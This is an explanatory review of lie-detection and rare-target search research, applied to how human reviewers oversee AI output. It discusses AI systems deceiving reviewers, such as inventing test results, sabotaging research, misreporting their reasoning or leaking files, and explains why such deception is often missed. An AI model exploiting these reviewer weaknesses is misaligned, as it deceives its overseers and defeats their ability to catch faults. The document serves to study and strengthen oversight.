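Asked how to spot a liar, people around the world most often mention averted eyes, which are not a valid sign of lying. An obvious explanation for poor accuracy is therefore that judges look for the wrong signs. The alternative is that the right signs are too weak to help much. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, compared the two explanations by splitting accuracy into three factors:

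accuracy = (how well behaviour predicts lying) × (how well behaviour predicts judgements) × (how well the two predictions match)

0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93

Each number is a correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The smallest factor, 0.36, measures how well a sender's behaviour predicts whether the sender is lying. The 0.63 measures how consistently judges respond to behaviour. The 0.93 means that the behaviour that makes people look deceptive is largely the behaviour that accompanies lying. If the match were perfect, accuracy would rise only from 0.21 to about 0.23. In other fields, cues predict the things that people judge with an average correlation of 0.80. If behaviour predicted lying that well, accuracy would rise to about 0.47.

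People are poor at describing how they judge whether someone is lying. Hartwig and Bond found that averted eyes had only a modest influence on judgements. Judges were much more likely to suspect people who seemed incompetent or ambivalent, or whose statements were implausible. Across 57 signs, the average correlation was 0.09 with actual lying and 0.25 with being judged a liar. Judges mostly interpret the signs in the right direction but rely on them far more than is warranted.

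The 0.93 is less certain than the other two factors. Hartwig and Bond calculated it by dividing 0.21 by the other two numbers, rather than measuring it. This assumes that whatever the measured behaviour leaves unexplained about lying is unrelated to whatever it leaves unexplained about judgement. Using typical figures from other fields instead, they estimated the match at between 0.73 and 0.86. Judges could then gain somewhat more by looking for better signs, but weak signs would still be the main limit.

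Levine instead attributes the few points above chance to a small proportion of very bad liars who give themselves away, while most people lie well enough that a judge can only guess. If judges were certain to get 8% of statements right and guessed at the other 92%, they would average 54%. This is compatible with Hartwig and Bond's result, because a sign that is obvious in a few liars and absent in the rest will look weak on average. Catching one clumsy liar is therefore very weak evidence of how well a reviewer would do against a competent one.

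Demeanour also causes errors. Some people seem honest and others seem shifty, and for most people this has little to do with whether they are telling the truth. Levine traces how honest someone seems to 11 behaviours and impressions that judges respond to as a whole. Judges tend to agree about who seems honest, so they make the same mistakes, believing smooth liars and doubting awkward truth-tellers. Adding more judges who see the same recording would do little to correct these mistakes.

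### What a warning changes

If people fail to suspect lies, warning them might help. McCornack and Levine (1990), in *When lovers become leery*, tested this with 107 unmarried couples, expecting moderate suspicion to make people better at detecting a partner's lies. Suspicion improved accuracy substantially, but only under certain conditions, and even the most suspicious group still leaned towards believing their partners.

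Two decades later, Kim and Levine (2011) compared that idea with the simpler one that suspicion makes people doubt lies and truths alike. They created three levels of suspicion among 91 people, who then watched interviews in which students denied cheating. The results fitted the simpler idea better. In Levine's summary of the findings, suspicion raises accuracy on lies, lowers it on truths, and barely changes the overall average.

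In experiments by Stel and colleagues (2020), people whom the experimenters had made distrustful judged truth-tellers to be more deceitful than liars. Levine doubts that this would hold more widely. The signs that people wrongly rely on are mostly uninformative, so relying on them more should push accuracy towards chance, not far below it. Levine suggests that the result could come from an unrepresentative set of senders, a risk in any experiment that uses only a few. Levine has a theory to defend, but the objection is consistent with Hartwig and Bond's data.

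In signal detection terms, a warning of this kind lowers the criterion without changing discrimination. Suppose a reviewer with roughly the average judge's discrimination and criterion examined the stream of 1,000 outputs, 10 of them harmful. The reviewer would catch about 4.8 of the harmful outputs and raise 386 false alarms. If a warning moved the criterion, c, from about 0.17 to −0.17, the reviewer would catch 6.1 and raise 519 false alarms. With equal numbers of lies and truths, the same shift would not change accuracy, so the downside of suspicion is easy to overlook in the laboratory.

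The experiments also limit what suspicion can achieve, because a judge who is warned about possible lies can only doubt the speaker. Outside the laboratory, a suspicious person can ask a third party, look at a receipt or wait for more information.

### How people find lies in daily life

Park and colleagues (2002) asked college students to recall a lie they had detected and explain how they had found out. Only about 2% had relied solely on the liar's words or manner at the time. According to *Lie detection in everyday life* (Sánchez, Masip and Herrero, 2021), most of the lies came to light through information from other people, physical evidence or similar sources. Confessions were another common route. Discovery often took days, weeks or months.

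People do not seem to learn from how they have caught lies in the past. Sánchez and Masip (2020), in *Do people detect deception the way they think they do?*, note that people still believe behaviour gives liars away, even though they have caught lies through evidence and what others told them.

Behaviour may still matter earlier, by raising suspicion. Almost nobody cites it when asked how they discovered a lie, but around 40% do when asked how they came to suspect one. An odd answer or a long pause can prompt someone to look for evidence, which they then use to decide whether they were lied to. This fits truth-default theory, in which odd behaviour can trigger suspicion even though it is a poor basis for judging whether someone is lying.

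Surveys of remembered lies, however, include only lies that people eventually discovered. They miss lies that left no evidence and that the liar never confessed. The surveys show that evidence exposes most of the lies people discover, but not what share of all lies people discover.

### What carries over to AI output

The 54% figure describes people who watch strangers and cannot check what they say. A written report from an AI system has no face or voice, but direct comparisons suggest that removing these misleading cues does not make people better at detecting lies. In *I Told You So!*, Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026) had 246 people judge true and invented accounts of bad experiences, such as accidents and crimes, as video, audio or a written transcript. The format made no significant difference to accuracy. Participants who knew more about which verbal signs are informative found true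 accounts slightly more credible, but they were no better at recognising invented ones. Bond and DePaulo likewise found no significant difference between transcripts and recordings with sound in how well people told lies from truths.

A fluent, confident explanation may seem trustworthy, much as a relaxed speaker does, and an AI system can write one whether or not the content is true. The style of a text may therefore mislead readers as a speaker's demeanour misleads listeners, although experiments on human speakers cannot show how strongly.

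The bigger difference is that a reviewer can check much of what an AI system produces. A programmer can run the code, open the cited source or compare a claimed test result with the log. In Bogaard and colleagues' experiment, a judge could not have determined from the transcript whether the accident had happened, so near-chance accuracy is a poor prediction for claims that a reviewer does check. Even without outside records, accuracy depends on the information a judge receives. Levine (2023) found that it ranged from about 30% to 65% depending on the questions an interviewer asked.

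Some claims by AI systems are as uncheckable as a stranger's story. If a system reports that it chose a method because it was more reliable, or that it noticed no problems, a reviewer may have only that statement to go on. Even extensive records do not always help. Shenoy and colleagues asked auditors to find sabotaged research, and the auditors' hit and false-alarm rates correspond to a d′ of about 0.5, roughly twice the lie-detection average but still poor. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but the result is a reason to doubt that seeing the work itself ensures that reviewers can tell good work from bad.

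The average across human liars is also a poor guide to any particular AI system. Levine's explanation depends on variation among people, a few of whom lie badly. An organisation may use thousands of copies of one model, so reviewers might catch nearly all of its attempts at deception or miss nearly all of them, depending on how well it deceives. Familiarity with a system they use every day could help reviewers. In the lie-detection studies that tested familiarity, judges who had already seen a sender were right 56% of the time, compared with 52% for those who had not. But judges also tended to believe familiar senders more, so familiarity can affect the criterion as well as discrimination.

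Applying truth-default theory to AI requires more caution. Levine states it for cases "when humans communicate with other humans", and none of the experiments described so far tests whether people presume honesty in an AI system. Some of the reasons for the default do apply, since most outputs are sound and checking everything is a burden. But many users know that AI systems make mistakes, and that knowledge could act as a constant trigger for suspicion. The theory doesn't cover AI models acting as reviewers, so any truth bias in them needs separate tests.

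Instructions to look for bugs also trigger suspicion, but perhaps the wrong kind, because they tell the reviewer to doubt the system's competence rather than its honesty. That reviewer may study every line of a program and never wonder whether the system invented the attached test results, much as participants in an experiment can follow instructions carefully without suspecting that a fellow participant is an actor. The total checking effort would look normal and the criterion for flagging bugs might be sensible, but the reviewer would still miss the deception because they never checked for it. A user who approves an agent's actions in the middle of other work is even closer to the truth-default, since a request for permission does not prompt the user to consider honesty at all.

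Another reason people believe each other is that calling someone a liar is a serious accusation, and ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney (2016) point out that a mistaken one could damage the accuser's reputation. This reason probably weakens when the sender is an AI system. Rejecting its output insults nobody, so reviewers may be more willing to flag it. The social risk returns when a colleague has submitted the output under their own name.

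General warnings should have the same effect on reviewers who can only judge what is in front of them. If reviewers can investigate, a warning could also make them check more, and actual checks can help them tell sound work from bad. The standard lie-detection experiment cannot measure that benefit because every judge sees the same recording and has nothing to look up. For the same reason, these studies provide almost no evidence on whether reviewers put in less effort when they expect sound work.

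The way people discover lies in daily life seems likely to work for AI output too, because it relies on evidence rather than the liar's face. Logs, independent tests and reports from other people can expose a false statement long after a reviewer has accepted it. Late discovery is useful if the organisation can still undo the damage, for example by removing a faulty change from a program before release, but much less useful if an agent has already sent confidential files to an outsider.

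## Experiments that vary how common lies are

Most of the experiments behind the 54% average gave judges as many lies as truths. A reviewer of AI output sees a much smaller share of harmful outputs, perhaps one in a hundred. When experimenters make lies rarer, judges become more accurate overall but no better at catching lies.

### The Park-Levine model

Levine credits the idea behind the veracity effect, in which people judge truths correctly more often than lies, to Hee Sun Park, then a master's student at the University of Hawaii. In 2001 Park and Levine worked out what it means for overall accuracy:

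overall accuracy = (accuracy on truths × share of truths) + (accuracy on lies × share of lies)

This equation only computes an average, so it fits any set of judgements. But if accuracy on truths and accuracy on lies each stay the same when the mix changes, it predicts that overall accuracy rises in a straight line as the share of truths grows.

Levine, Kim, Park and Hughes tested the prediction in 2006 with eight mixes of honest and dishonest messages, from all lies to all truths. When half of the messages were honest, judges were right about 67% of the truths and 34% of the lies. The model's predictions fell within about 2.6 percentage points of the observed accuracy. Applying the 67% and 34% rates to 1,000 messages gives these results.

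| Share of honest messages | Lies in 1,000 | Lies caught | Truths called lies | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 340 | 0 | 34% |
| 50% | 500 | 170 | 165 | 50.5% |
| 90% | 100 | 34 | 297 | 64% |
| 99% | 10 | 3.4 | 327 | 67% |

In the last row, with 990 truths and 10 lies, the judges are right two times out of three, but they miss most of the lies and accuse about 327 honest people. Their hit rate of 34% and false-alarm rate of 33% are almost equal, giving a d′ of about 0.03, so they can barely tell lies from truths. About one in 97 of their accusations is correct, compared with one in 100 if they accused people at random.

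Even much better lie detection would produce many false accusations at this base rate, as the equations in *Detecting Infrequent Deception* show for polygraph screening.

The model also changes how to read the familiar 54% accuracy figure. Bond and DePaulo's averages of 61% for truths and 47% for lies combine to 54% only when half the statements are true. The same judges would score about 61% if 99% of the statements were true, and about 47% if 99% were lies. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis in light of the field's near-universal use of 50–50 designs.

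### Why the line rises

The slope of the line is accuracy on truths minus accuracy on lies. In terms of the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F, that is

slope = (1 − F) − H

The slope is positive whenever H and F add up to less than 100%, that is, whenever judges would believe more than half of an evenly mixed set. A positive slope therefore reflects how readily people believe, and even judges with excellent discrimination can show one. The reviewer who flags 80% of harmful outputs and 3% of sound ones would be 80% accurate if every output were harmful and 97% accurate if none were. The accuracy of someone who accepts everything would rise from zero to 100%.

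A change that makes people more trusting can thus make them appear to perform better. Levine describes a "probing effect", in which questioning a speaker makes observers more likely to believe the answer but no more accurate when half the statements are lies. Suppose questioning led the judges in the table to believe 10 percentage points more of both the truths and the lies. On the stream with 10 lies, their accuracy would rise from 67% to about 76%, while the lies they caught would fall from 3.4 to 2.4. A reviewer who only asks an AI system to justify its work, and checks nothing else, might face a similar risk, though Levine adds that well-chosen questions can improve accuracy.

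Judges in many lie-detection experiments cannot question the speaker, and some researchers expect conversation to change the results. Levine, Clare and colleagues therefore varied the share of truths in three interactive experiments with 120, 205 and 243 people (*The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*, 2014). In all three, accuracy rose in a straight line as that share increased. The average correlation was 0.61, so the share of truths accounted for a little over a third of the variation in accuracy. The effect appeared whether judges took part in the conversation or only watched, and whether or not they already knew the speaker.

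The argument continued after these results. The communication researcher Judee Burgoon defends interpersonal deception theory, which holds that people are sensitive to whether a partner is lying and that interaction makes an important difference. *Base Rates, Deception Detection, and Deception Theory* (Park and Levine, 2015), a reply to Burgoon, reanalyses her own interactive data and concludes that people are insensitive to deceit in conversation too. Accuracy that rises with the share of honest messages is not enough to show insensitivity, because sensitive judges produce the same pattern if they lean towards belief. Researchers have to compare hits and false alarms directly, and in the 2006 experiment, at least, the two were practically equal.

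### A better average with the same scrutiny

In the Park-Levine model, the chance of catching any one lie stays constant as lies become rare. Judges' average accuracy still rises, because they judge truths correctly more often than lies. This explains why reviewers look accurate when nearly everything they see is sound, but it does not by itself show that they scrutinise each item less.

The 2006 results also count against one kind of decline in scrutiny, in which judges become more trusting as lies become rarer. If judges who saw 90% truths had believed 20 percentage points more of both the truths and the lies, they would have been right about 87% of the truths and 14% of the lies. Their overall accuracy would have been 80% instead of the predicted 64%, a gap large enough to be obvious. The good fit between the prediction and the results therefore suggests that judges did not greatly relax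 or tighten their criterion for believing a statement as the proportion of lies changed.

Overall accuracy is a much weaker check on reviewers who can tell good work from bad. When harmful outputs are rare, as in the earlier stream of 1,000 outputs, missing more of them barely changes overall accuracy.

These experiments also can show little about checking effort, because judges cannot choose how much to inspect. In visual search, where people decide when to stop looking, they are more likely to miss a given target when targets are rare, an effect the Park-Levine formula does not predict.

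### When judges expect honesty

To test whether expectations matter separately from the actual mix of lies and truths, an experimenter has to change what judges believe about the mix while keeping the mix the same. Street and Richardson (2015), in *Lies, Damn Lies, and Expectations*, told judges that 20%, 50% or 80% of the speakers would be honest, but every judge saw equal numbers of lies and truths.

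The full results are in Street's doctoral thesis, *Lie Detection* (2013). The 83 judges, all first-year psychology students, watched 18 people describe a visit abroad that might be invented. During each recording, they held down one of two keys to show whether they currently believed the speaker, then gave a final verdict.

| Share of honest speakers, according to the instructions | Lies caught | Truths called lies | Overall accuracy |
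|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 59% | 45% | 57% |
| 50% | 58% | 33% | 62% |
| 80% | 34% | 21% | 56% |

The judges who expected 80% honesty caught 34% of the lies, compared with 58% for those who correctly expected an even split. Lies were equally common for both groups, so their actual frequency cannot explain the difference. Expecting honesty mainly made the judges more reluctant to call something a lie. Calculated from the group averages, the response criterion (c) rises from about −0.05 when judges expected mostly lies to 0.6 when they expected mostly truths, while discrimination (d′) is 0.35 in one of these groups and 0.39 in the other. The group that expected an even split had a d′ of about 0.6, but Street found no reliable difference in discrimination across the three groups.

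This would be a sensible policy if the expectation were correct. Suppose 80% of 1,000 speakers were honest. Judges with the hit and false-alarm rates of the 80% group would be right 70% of the time, compared with 65% for judges with the rates of the 50% group. The more trusting judges would wrongly accuse 168 honest speakers instead of 264, but they would also catch 68 of the 200 lies instead of 116. That would be worse overall if missing a lie is much worse than doubting a truth.

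Expecting lies had a weaker effect. Early in each recording, when the speaker had revealed little, judges told to expect mostly lies leaned towards disbelief. By the final verdict that lean had gone, and they called 48% of the statements honest. Street suggests that liars try to look honest, so judges see more apparently honest behaviour the longer they watch. A suspicious reviewer could lose their suspicion in the same way while reading a long, fluent explanation from an AI system that they have no way to check.

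Judges may have shifted their answers partly to match the number they had heard. The group that expected 80% honesty came close, calling 72% of the statements honest. But the group that expected 20% called 48% honest, so matching cannot fully explain the shift.

The judges also learned the supposed base rate from an instruction, whereas a reviewer of AI output often learns it from months of sound work. In Levine and colleagues' interactive experiments, some judges had previously seen truths and others had previously seen lies, and in both groups accuracy varied with the mix of truths and lies. This result doesn't show whether a run of truths made judges less likely to catch the next lie.

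### Default or informed guess

Levine and Street agree that people lean towards belief, but disagree about why. In Levine's truth-default theory, people believe by default because the possibility of deceit does not come to mind. Street told the Association for Psychological Science's *First Person* that people have no built-in tendency to believe others. In this view, people make informed judgements that happen to come out as "true" more often than "false".

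Street (2015) sets this out in *ALIED* as adaptive lie detector theory. The theory separates evidence about a particular statement, such as a confession that it is false, from general knowledge about the situation, such as "salespeople often lie to me". People rely more on general knowledge when evidence about the statement is weak. Since most people are honest most of the time and liars give few reliable signs, it usually makes sense to guess "true". Where people expect lies, the same process should make them lean towards disbelief. Street cites police officers, who expect suspects to lie and tend to disbelieve them.

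Street, Bischof and colleagues (2015), in *Inferring Others’ Hidden Thoughts*, tested the proposed trade-off on 80 people. The experiment had three stages:

- Participants learned how well four signs, such as a higher-pitched voice, predicted honesty in players who denied cheating at a trivia game. Each sign came with 40 practice trials and feedback. Depending on the sign, between 20% and 80% of the players who showed it were honest.
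- Half of the participants then read that the game was easy, so most players had no need to cheat and their denials were true. The others read that it was hard, so most players had cheated and were lying.
- All participants judged 80 more denials without feedback, seeing one sign for each.

The players were invented, so the experimenters could fix exactly how informative each sign was. When a sign was useless because half of the players who showed it were honest, participants called 67% of the denials true if they thought the game was easy and 41% if they thought it was hard. The gap shrank as the signs became better indicators of either honesty or lying. This is good evidence that people can use general knowledge when other evidence is weak, and that doing so can bias them towards belief or disbelief.

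It is less clear how people combine the sign and the context. Street and colleagues compared a model in which people weigh both with one in which they use only the more informative of the two. The first model fitted the group averages somewhat better, but the models did about equally well for individuals. Both were off by roughly 27 percentage points when predicting new participants' judgements.

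The experiment also lacked a group that received no information about the context. Street and colleagues expect that people in such a group would lean towards belief, as truth-default theory also predicts. Every participant knew from the start that the task was to spot liars, so the experiment could not show how people judge statements when the possibility of deceit never occurs to them.

Another experiment in Street's thesis tests more directly whether people believe by default. In it, 45 people rated statements as they listened. Those who had to choose between "lie" and "truth" leaned towards belief throughout. Those who could also choose "unsure" did so more than a third of the time at the start and 17% of the time by the end, and they showed no reliable bias. Street concludes that people can understand a statement without first believing it, and that much of the truth bias comes from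 forcing them to guess.

The data were weak, however, and over the whole recording favoured the absence of a bias in the "unsure" group by odds of only 1.6 to 1. In a later experiment in the thesis, offering an "unsure" option increased the truth bias, because people used it in place of "lie". An "unsure" button might therefore reveal a reviewer's doubts, or the reviewer might use it for some outputs they would otherwise have flagged.

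Street also objects that truth-default theory has no complete list of the triggers that can make people suspicious. If someone disbelieves a statement, a defender of the theory can always say that something must have triggered suspicion, which makes the theory hard to refute. Street acknowledges that adaptive lie detector theory has a similar gap. It does not specify which general knowledge people will use or how they combine it, so a failed prediction could mean that the judge was relying on some other belief about the situation.

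One of Street's predictions is easier to test because it modifies the Park-Levine model. If judges expect lies, the line should reverse, with accuracy rising as lies become more common. The results for the 83 students only partly support this. If those who expected 80% honesty had kept the same hit and false-alarm rates on other mixes, their accuracy would have risen from 34% with all lies to 79% with all truths. For those who expected 20% honesty, it would have gone from 59% to 55%. Expecting lies flattened the line but hardly reversed it. This fits Street's claim that expectations matter, but telling judges to expect lies may not fully overcome a tendency to believe people.

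### A reviewer who hears that a system is 99% reliable

For a reviewer of AI output, the two theories have different practical consequences. Suppose a manager tells the reviewer that 99% of a system's outputs are sound. If people weigh evidence together with context, as in the better-fitting of Street and colleagues' models, then

P(sound | sign) = VC / [VC + (1 − V)(1 − C)]

where C is the share of outputs that the reviewer expects to be sound, and V is the share of outputs with this sign that would be sound if harmful and sound outputs were equally common. Take a fairly strong warning sign with a V of 20%. A reviewer who expects half of all outputs to be sound will give an output with this sign a 20% chance of being sound. If the reviewer expects 80% to be sound, the chance is 50%, and if the reviewer expects 99%, it is 96%. The reviewer has seen the same sign in each case, but after hearing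 the 99% figure will probably dismiss it.

Adaptive lie detector theory therefore predicts that the announcement will mostly affect outputs with faint or ambiguous faults. If a program fails a test that only faulty programs fail, V is zero and the reviewer should reject it however reliable the system usually is. The announcement should also matter less to someone who already expected 99% of outputs to be sound.

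According to truth-default theory, an unsuspicious reviewer does not do this weighing. Hearing "99%" instead of "95%" should make little difference, because the reviewer would have believed the output anyway. Only a trigger for suspicion would change that, and the announcement might be one, because it could remind the reviewer of the other 1%.

*Automated Trust* (Levine, 2026) extends truth-default theory to how people deal with AI. It opens with students who used references that an AI system had made up. This fits the theory, because a student who never wonders whether a reference exists has no reason to look for it. But a student in a hurry might suspect that a reference is false and still not check it, so such cases alone cannot show that the student was in a truth-default state.

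The wording of an announced lie rate may matter as much as the rate itself. In *Adaptive Lie Detection and Perceived Prevalence of False Reports* (Helm, 2023), 340 adults in the UK evaluated a written case in which a girl accused her teacher of sexual assault. Some first read that about 92–96% of such allegations are true, others read the equivalent statement that about 4–8% are false, and a control group read neither.

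Participants rated the honesty and accuracy of each side's testimony from 0 to 10. In the control group, the girl's average rating was 0.9 points higher than the teacher's. The "92–96% true" wording widened this gap to 2.1 points and more than doubled the odds of a guilty verdict. With the "4–8% false" wording the gap disappeared, though verdicts did not differ reliably from the control group's. Yet participants who read the "4–8% false" wording gave the lowest estimates of how common false allegations are, averaging 8%, compared with 14% for the "92–96% true" wording and 30% for the control group.

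Helm's explanation is that people judge more by the gist of a figure, such as "most allegations are true" or "some allegations are false", than by the figure itself. If this holds for AI output, reviewers who hear "99% of outputs are sound" may become more accepting than if they had heard no figure, while those who hear "1 output in 100 is harmful" may become more wary. Helm used a single written case with no known right answer, so the study shows a change in whom people believed but doesn't show whether they became better or worse at detecting falsehoods.

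An experiment with AI output could test the two theories against each other. Reviewers would examine the same outputs, some with subtle faults and some with obvious ones, after hearing that the system is 90%, 99% or 99.9% reliable. Street's theory predicts that as the stated reliability rises, reviewers will catch fewer of the subtle faults but about as many of the obvious ones. Levine's theory predicts that the stated reliability will make little difference unless it makes reviewers suspicious.

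Such an experiment would also have to let reviewers decide how much to inspect. In Street's experiments, judges always had the recording or the sign in front of them, so strong evidence could outweigh the context. But a reviewer who is told that outputs are "99% reliable" and approves one without reading it will miss even an obvious fault.

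## Search and monitoring experiments with rare targets

In a visual search experiment, people look for a target in a cluttered picture and decide when to stop. They miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect.

### Looking for tools in cluttered pictures

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to find tools in pictures made to resemble X-rayed luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, explains that the volunteers were not experts because an experiment needs thousands of pictures to include even a handful of rare targets, and a radiologist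 might take a year to read that many cases.

Fleck and Mitroff ran a similar experiment in which people looked for tools among toys, clothes, birds and fruit. Ten of the participants could not change an answer. Their results are below, with d′ and c calculated from the group averages.

| Pictures with a tool | Tools missed | False alarms | Discrimination (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
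| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 | 1.4 |

Misses tripled, but the participants could tell tools from other objects as well as before. They had only become less willing to say "tool". Each row is based on fewer than ten false alarms, so the perfect agreement in d′ is partly luck.

Between the first row and the last, hits fell by about a quarter, but false alarms fell by more than 90%. Skipping whole pictures would not produce this pattern, because someone who ignored a quarter of the pictures would lose about a quarter of both the hits and the false alarms.

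The participants did not overreact to rarity either. Under the formula for the best criterion, c should rise by about 1.0 as prevalence falls from 50% to 2%, if the seriousness of each error stays fixed, and it rose by 0.8. But their criterion was already questionable at 50% prevalence. Their c of 0.6 suits someone who minds a false alarm about nine times as much as a miss, even though the instructions had stressed that no tool should get through.

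### Radiologists and airport screeners

In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 mammograms (breast X-rays), 50 of them showing cancer, into the ordinary screening workload of 14 hospital radiologists over nine months. This raised the prevalence of cancer from about 0.3% to only about 1%. Nine months after that phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where the prevalence was 50% and they knew they were in a study.

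The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. They also raised fewer false alarms in the clinic, 20% compared with 27%, although that difference could be due to chance. These rates put c at about 0.2 in the clinic and −0.3 in the laboratory. Discrimination was lower in the clinic, with a d′ of 1.4 compared with 1.8, but each case was read only once there, which is too few readings to establish a real difference.

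Most of the missed cancers were visible. Of the 15 that the radiologists missed in the clinic, all six laboratory readers found the same seven, and each of the other eight was found by at least one reader.

The two settings differed in more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation cannot explain the result, because radiologists should try harder for real patients than for an experiment. But in the laboratory, a false alarm did not send a healthy woman for more tests. Radiologists with less reason to avoid false alarms would flag more cases and so catch more cancers, even if prevalence had no effect on them.

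An earlier laboratory study by Gur and colleagues (2003) found no significant effect of prevalence on how accurately radiologists detected disease, which seems to conflict with this study. However, it measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC, as for the software detectors), which reflects how well radiologists distinguish diseased from healthy cases, regardless of their criterion, meaning how much evidence they need before reporting disease. When Gur and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2008, they found that the radiologists' confidence ratings had shifted with prevalence, as would be expected if their criterion had changed.

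Airport screeners also miss more threats when threats are rare. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes an experiment in which newly trained screeners looked for guns, knives and bombs in five sets of X-rayed bags. Threats were common only in the fourth set. The screeners detected threats better in that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, where threats were rare again. Peltier and Becker (2017) point out in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* that a similar burst of frequent targets in an earlier laboratory experiment also increased false alarms. The burst therefore probably made participants more willing to report a target.

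Most of these experiments don't test prevalences below 1% or 2%. For rarer targets, the best evidence comes from a game in which players screened luggage for 78 kinds of illegal item. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. In *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), Mitroff and Biggs fit a logarithmic curve to the data, on which each tenfold fall in frequency lowers the detection rate by about the same number of percentage points. Some of the rare items may also have been harder to recognise.

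In the game, players' chance of spotting an item depended on how often that particular item appeared. So a programmer who finds an ordinary bug in AI-written code every day may still be poor at noticing a forged test result if forged results appear once a year.

### The size of the effect and the role of feedback

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a low prevalence of 1% to 30% with a medium prevalence of 40% to 60%. The paper reports differences in standard deviations, where 1 equals the typical spread between people.

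- The criterion was stricter at low prevalence by 1.80 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.46 to 2.14.
- Discrimination was lower at low prevalence by 0.13 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.37, so there may be no difference at all.

A shift of 1.80 is very large for a psychology experiment. Caruso and colleagues expect the shift in a new study to fall between 0.10 and 3.50, so its direction is much more predictable than its size. The shift grew by about half a standard deviation for every ten percentage points the gap in prevalence widened. They found no reliable difference between novices and professionals.

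The true average shift may be smaller than the reported one. Small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, which can happen when journals reject small studies with weak results, though Caruso and colleagues think real differences between the tasks are a likelier cause. A second problem is that they had usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons. Neither problem seems likely to reverse the finding, but both are reasons not to rely on the exact figure.

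Feedback makes the effect stronger. In studies where people were told after every picture whether they had been right, the criterion shifted by about one standard deviation more than in studies without feedback, although the interval around that difference is wide, from 0.08 to 1.86. When targets are rare, nearly all of the feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so searchers learn to expect no target.

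When targets become rare and people get no feedback, they sometimes become less strict about what counts as a target. Levari and colleagues (2018) asked people to sort items such as coloured dots and threatening faces, and found that as one category became rare, people began to include borderline cases in it. Lyu and colleagues (2021) found the same widening when they withheld feedback, but when they gave feedback, people missed more of the rare targets, which is the usual low-prevalence effect. In searches of more realistic images, such as those for road hazards or cancerous blood cells, withholding feedback removed the low-prevalence effect but did not reverse it.

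Caruso and colleagues suggest that laboratory studies with constant feedback may overstate the effect in many workplaces. This could apply to AI review, where nobody marks each decision right or wrong. But Fleck and Mitroff gave no feedback, and their participants still missed three times as many rare tools. A notice on the screen had told them the prevalence before every 200 pictures, which may have been enough to cause the effect. Reviewers of AI output often know that a system is nearly always right, and they usually hear about false alarms much sooner than about misses.

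### Why people miss rare targets

Researchers calculate the criterion from yes-or-no answers, so a stricter criterion does not show what a person did before answering. They have proposed several mechanisms that could make it stricter, and more than one may operate in the same search.

Someone who expects to find nothing may stop searching before reaching the target. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, gradually varied prevalence, the share of trials containing a target, between 100% and zero. As prevalence fell, people needed more evidence to report a target and took less time to decide that there was none. They concluded that prevalence changes two separate criteria, one for judging each object and one for ending the search.

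Eye movements support this account. In Peltier and Becker's (2016) experiment at 10% prevalence, people had never looked directly at the target in 76% of their misses. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019) also reports that searchers look at fewer objects as prevalence falls.

Peltier and Becker (2017) had 141 students look for a T among similar shapes, with a target in 10% of the displays. Students who searched longer before answering "absent" tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.79. Traits associated with a higher hit rate, such as a good visual memory, were not associated with more false alarms, so students with these traits were not simply readier to report a target.

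Making everyone slow down has worked less well. When Wolfe and colleagues (2007) penalised people for answering too fast, misses stayed high. Fleck and Mitroff suggest that people may have waited before starting to search, or been distracted by monitoring their own speed. A minimum time per item does not ensure that people spend that time looking.

In the other 24% of misses in the eye-tracking experiment, people looked at the target and rejected it. Peltier and Becker also found that when targets were rare, people spent less time looking at harmless objects and more time looking at targets. They interpret this as evidence that people start by presuming each object is harmless, so a glance is enough to confirm that an ordinary object is harmless, but people need more evidence to call something a target.

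**Activation thresholds.** People searching a picture first form a quick impression of the whole, then look closely only at objects whose resemblance to the target exceeds some threshold. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) proposes that this threshold rises when targets are rare.

They offer this to explain the results of an experiment that tested whether the low-prevalence effect would shrink if people could not quit early. In one version of the task, people searched a series of still displays of 24 letters. In the other, letters drifted across the screen continuously for 24 minutes, and people pressed a key only when they saw a target. If quitting early caused most of the extra misses, the effect should have been smaller in the moving version, but it was about the same size in both. Across the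 two versions, people found 48.4% of the targets when 40% of the displays contained one and 43.5% when 10% did.

A second experiment kept targets common overall but made one target letter rarer than the other. Half of the displays contained a target, so people had no reason to give up sooner, yet they found the more common letter in 41.4% of the displays that contained it and the rarer one in 36.8%.

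These differences are only about five percentage points, so it is hard to be sure the effect was equally strong in both versions. Participants also did the task online without eye tracking, so some may have "quit" the moving display by looking away. Becker and colleagues inferred the higher threshold from the pattern of detections and did not measure it.

If they are right, the threshold could explain why people fail to look at most of the rare targets they miss and yet show no consistent loss of discrimination. Ending a search at random would make them miss obvious and faint targets alike. A higher threshold mainly makes people skip the least suspicious objects, including harmless ones that might have caused false alarms, so it acts like a strict criterion that they apply before they look.

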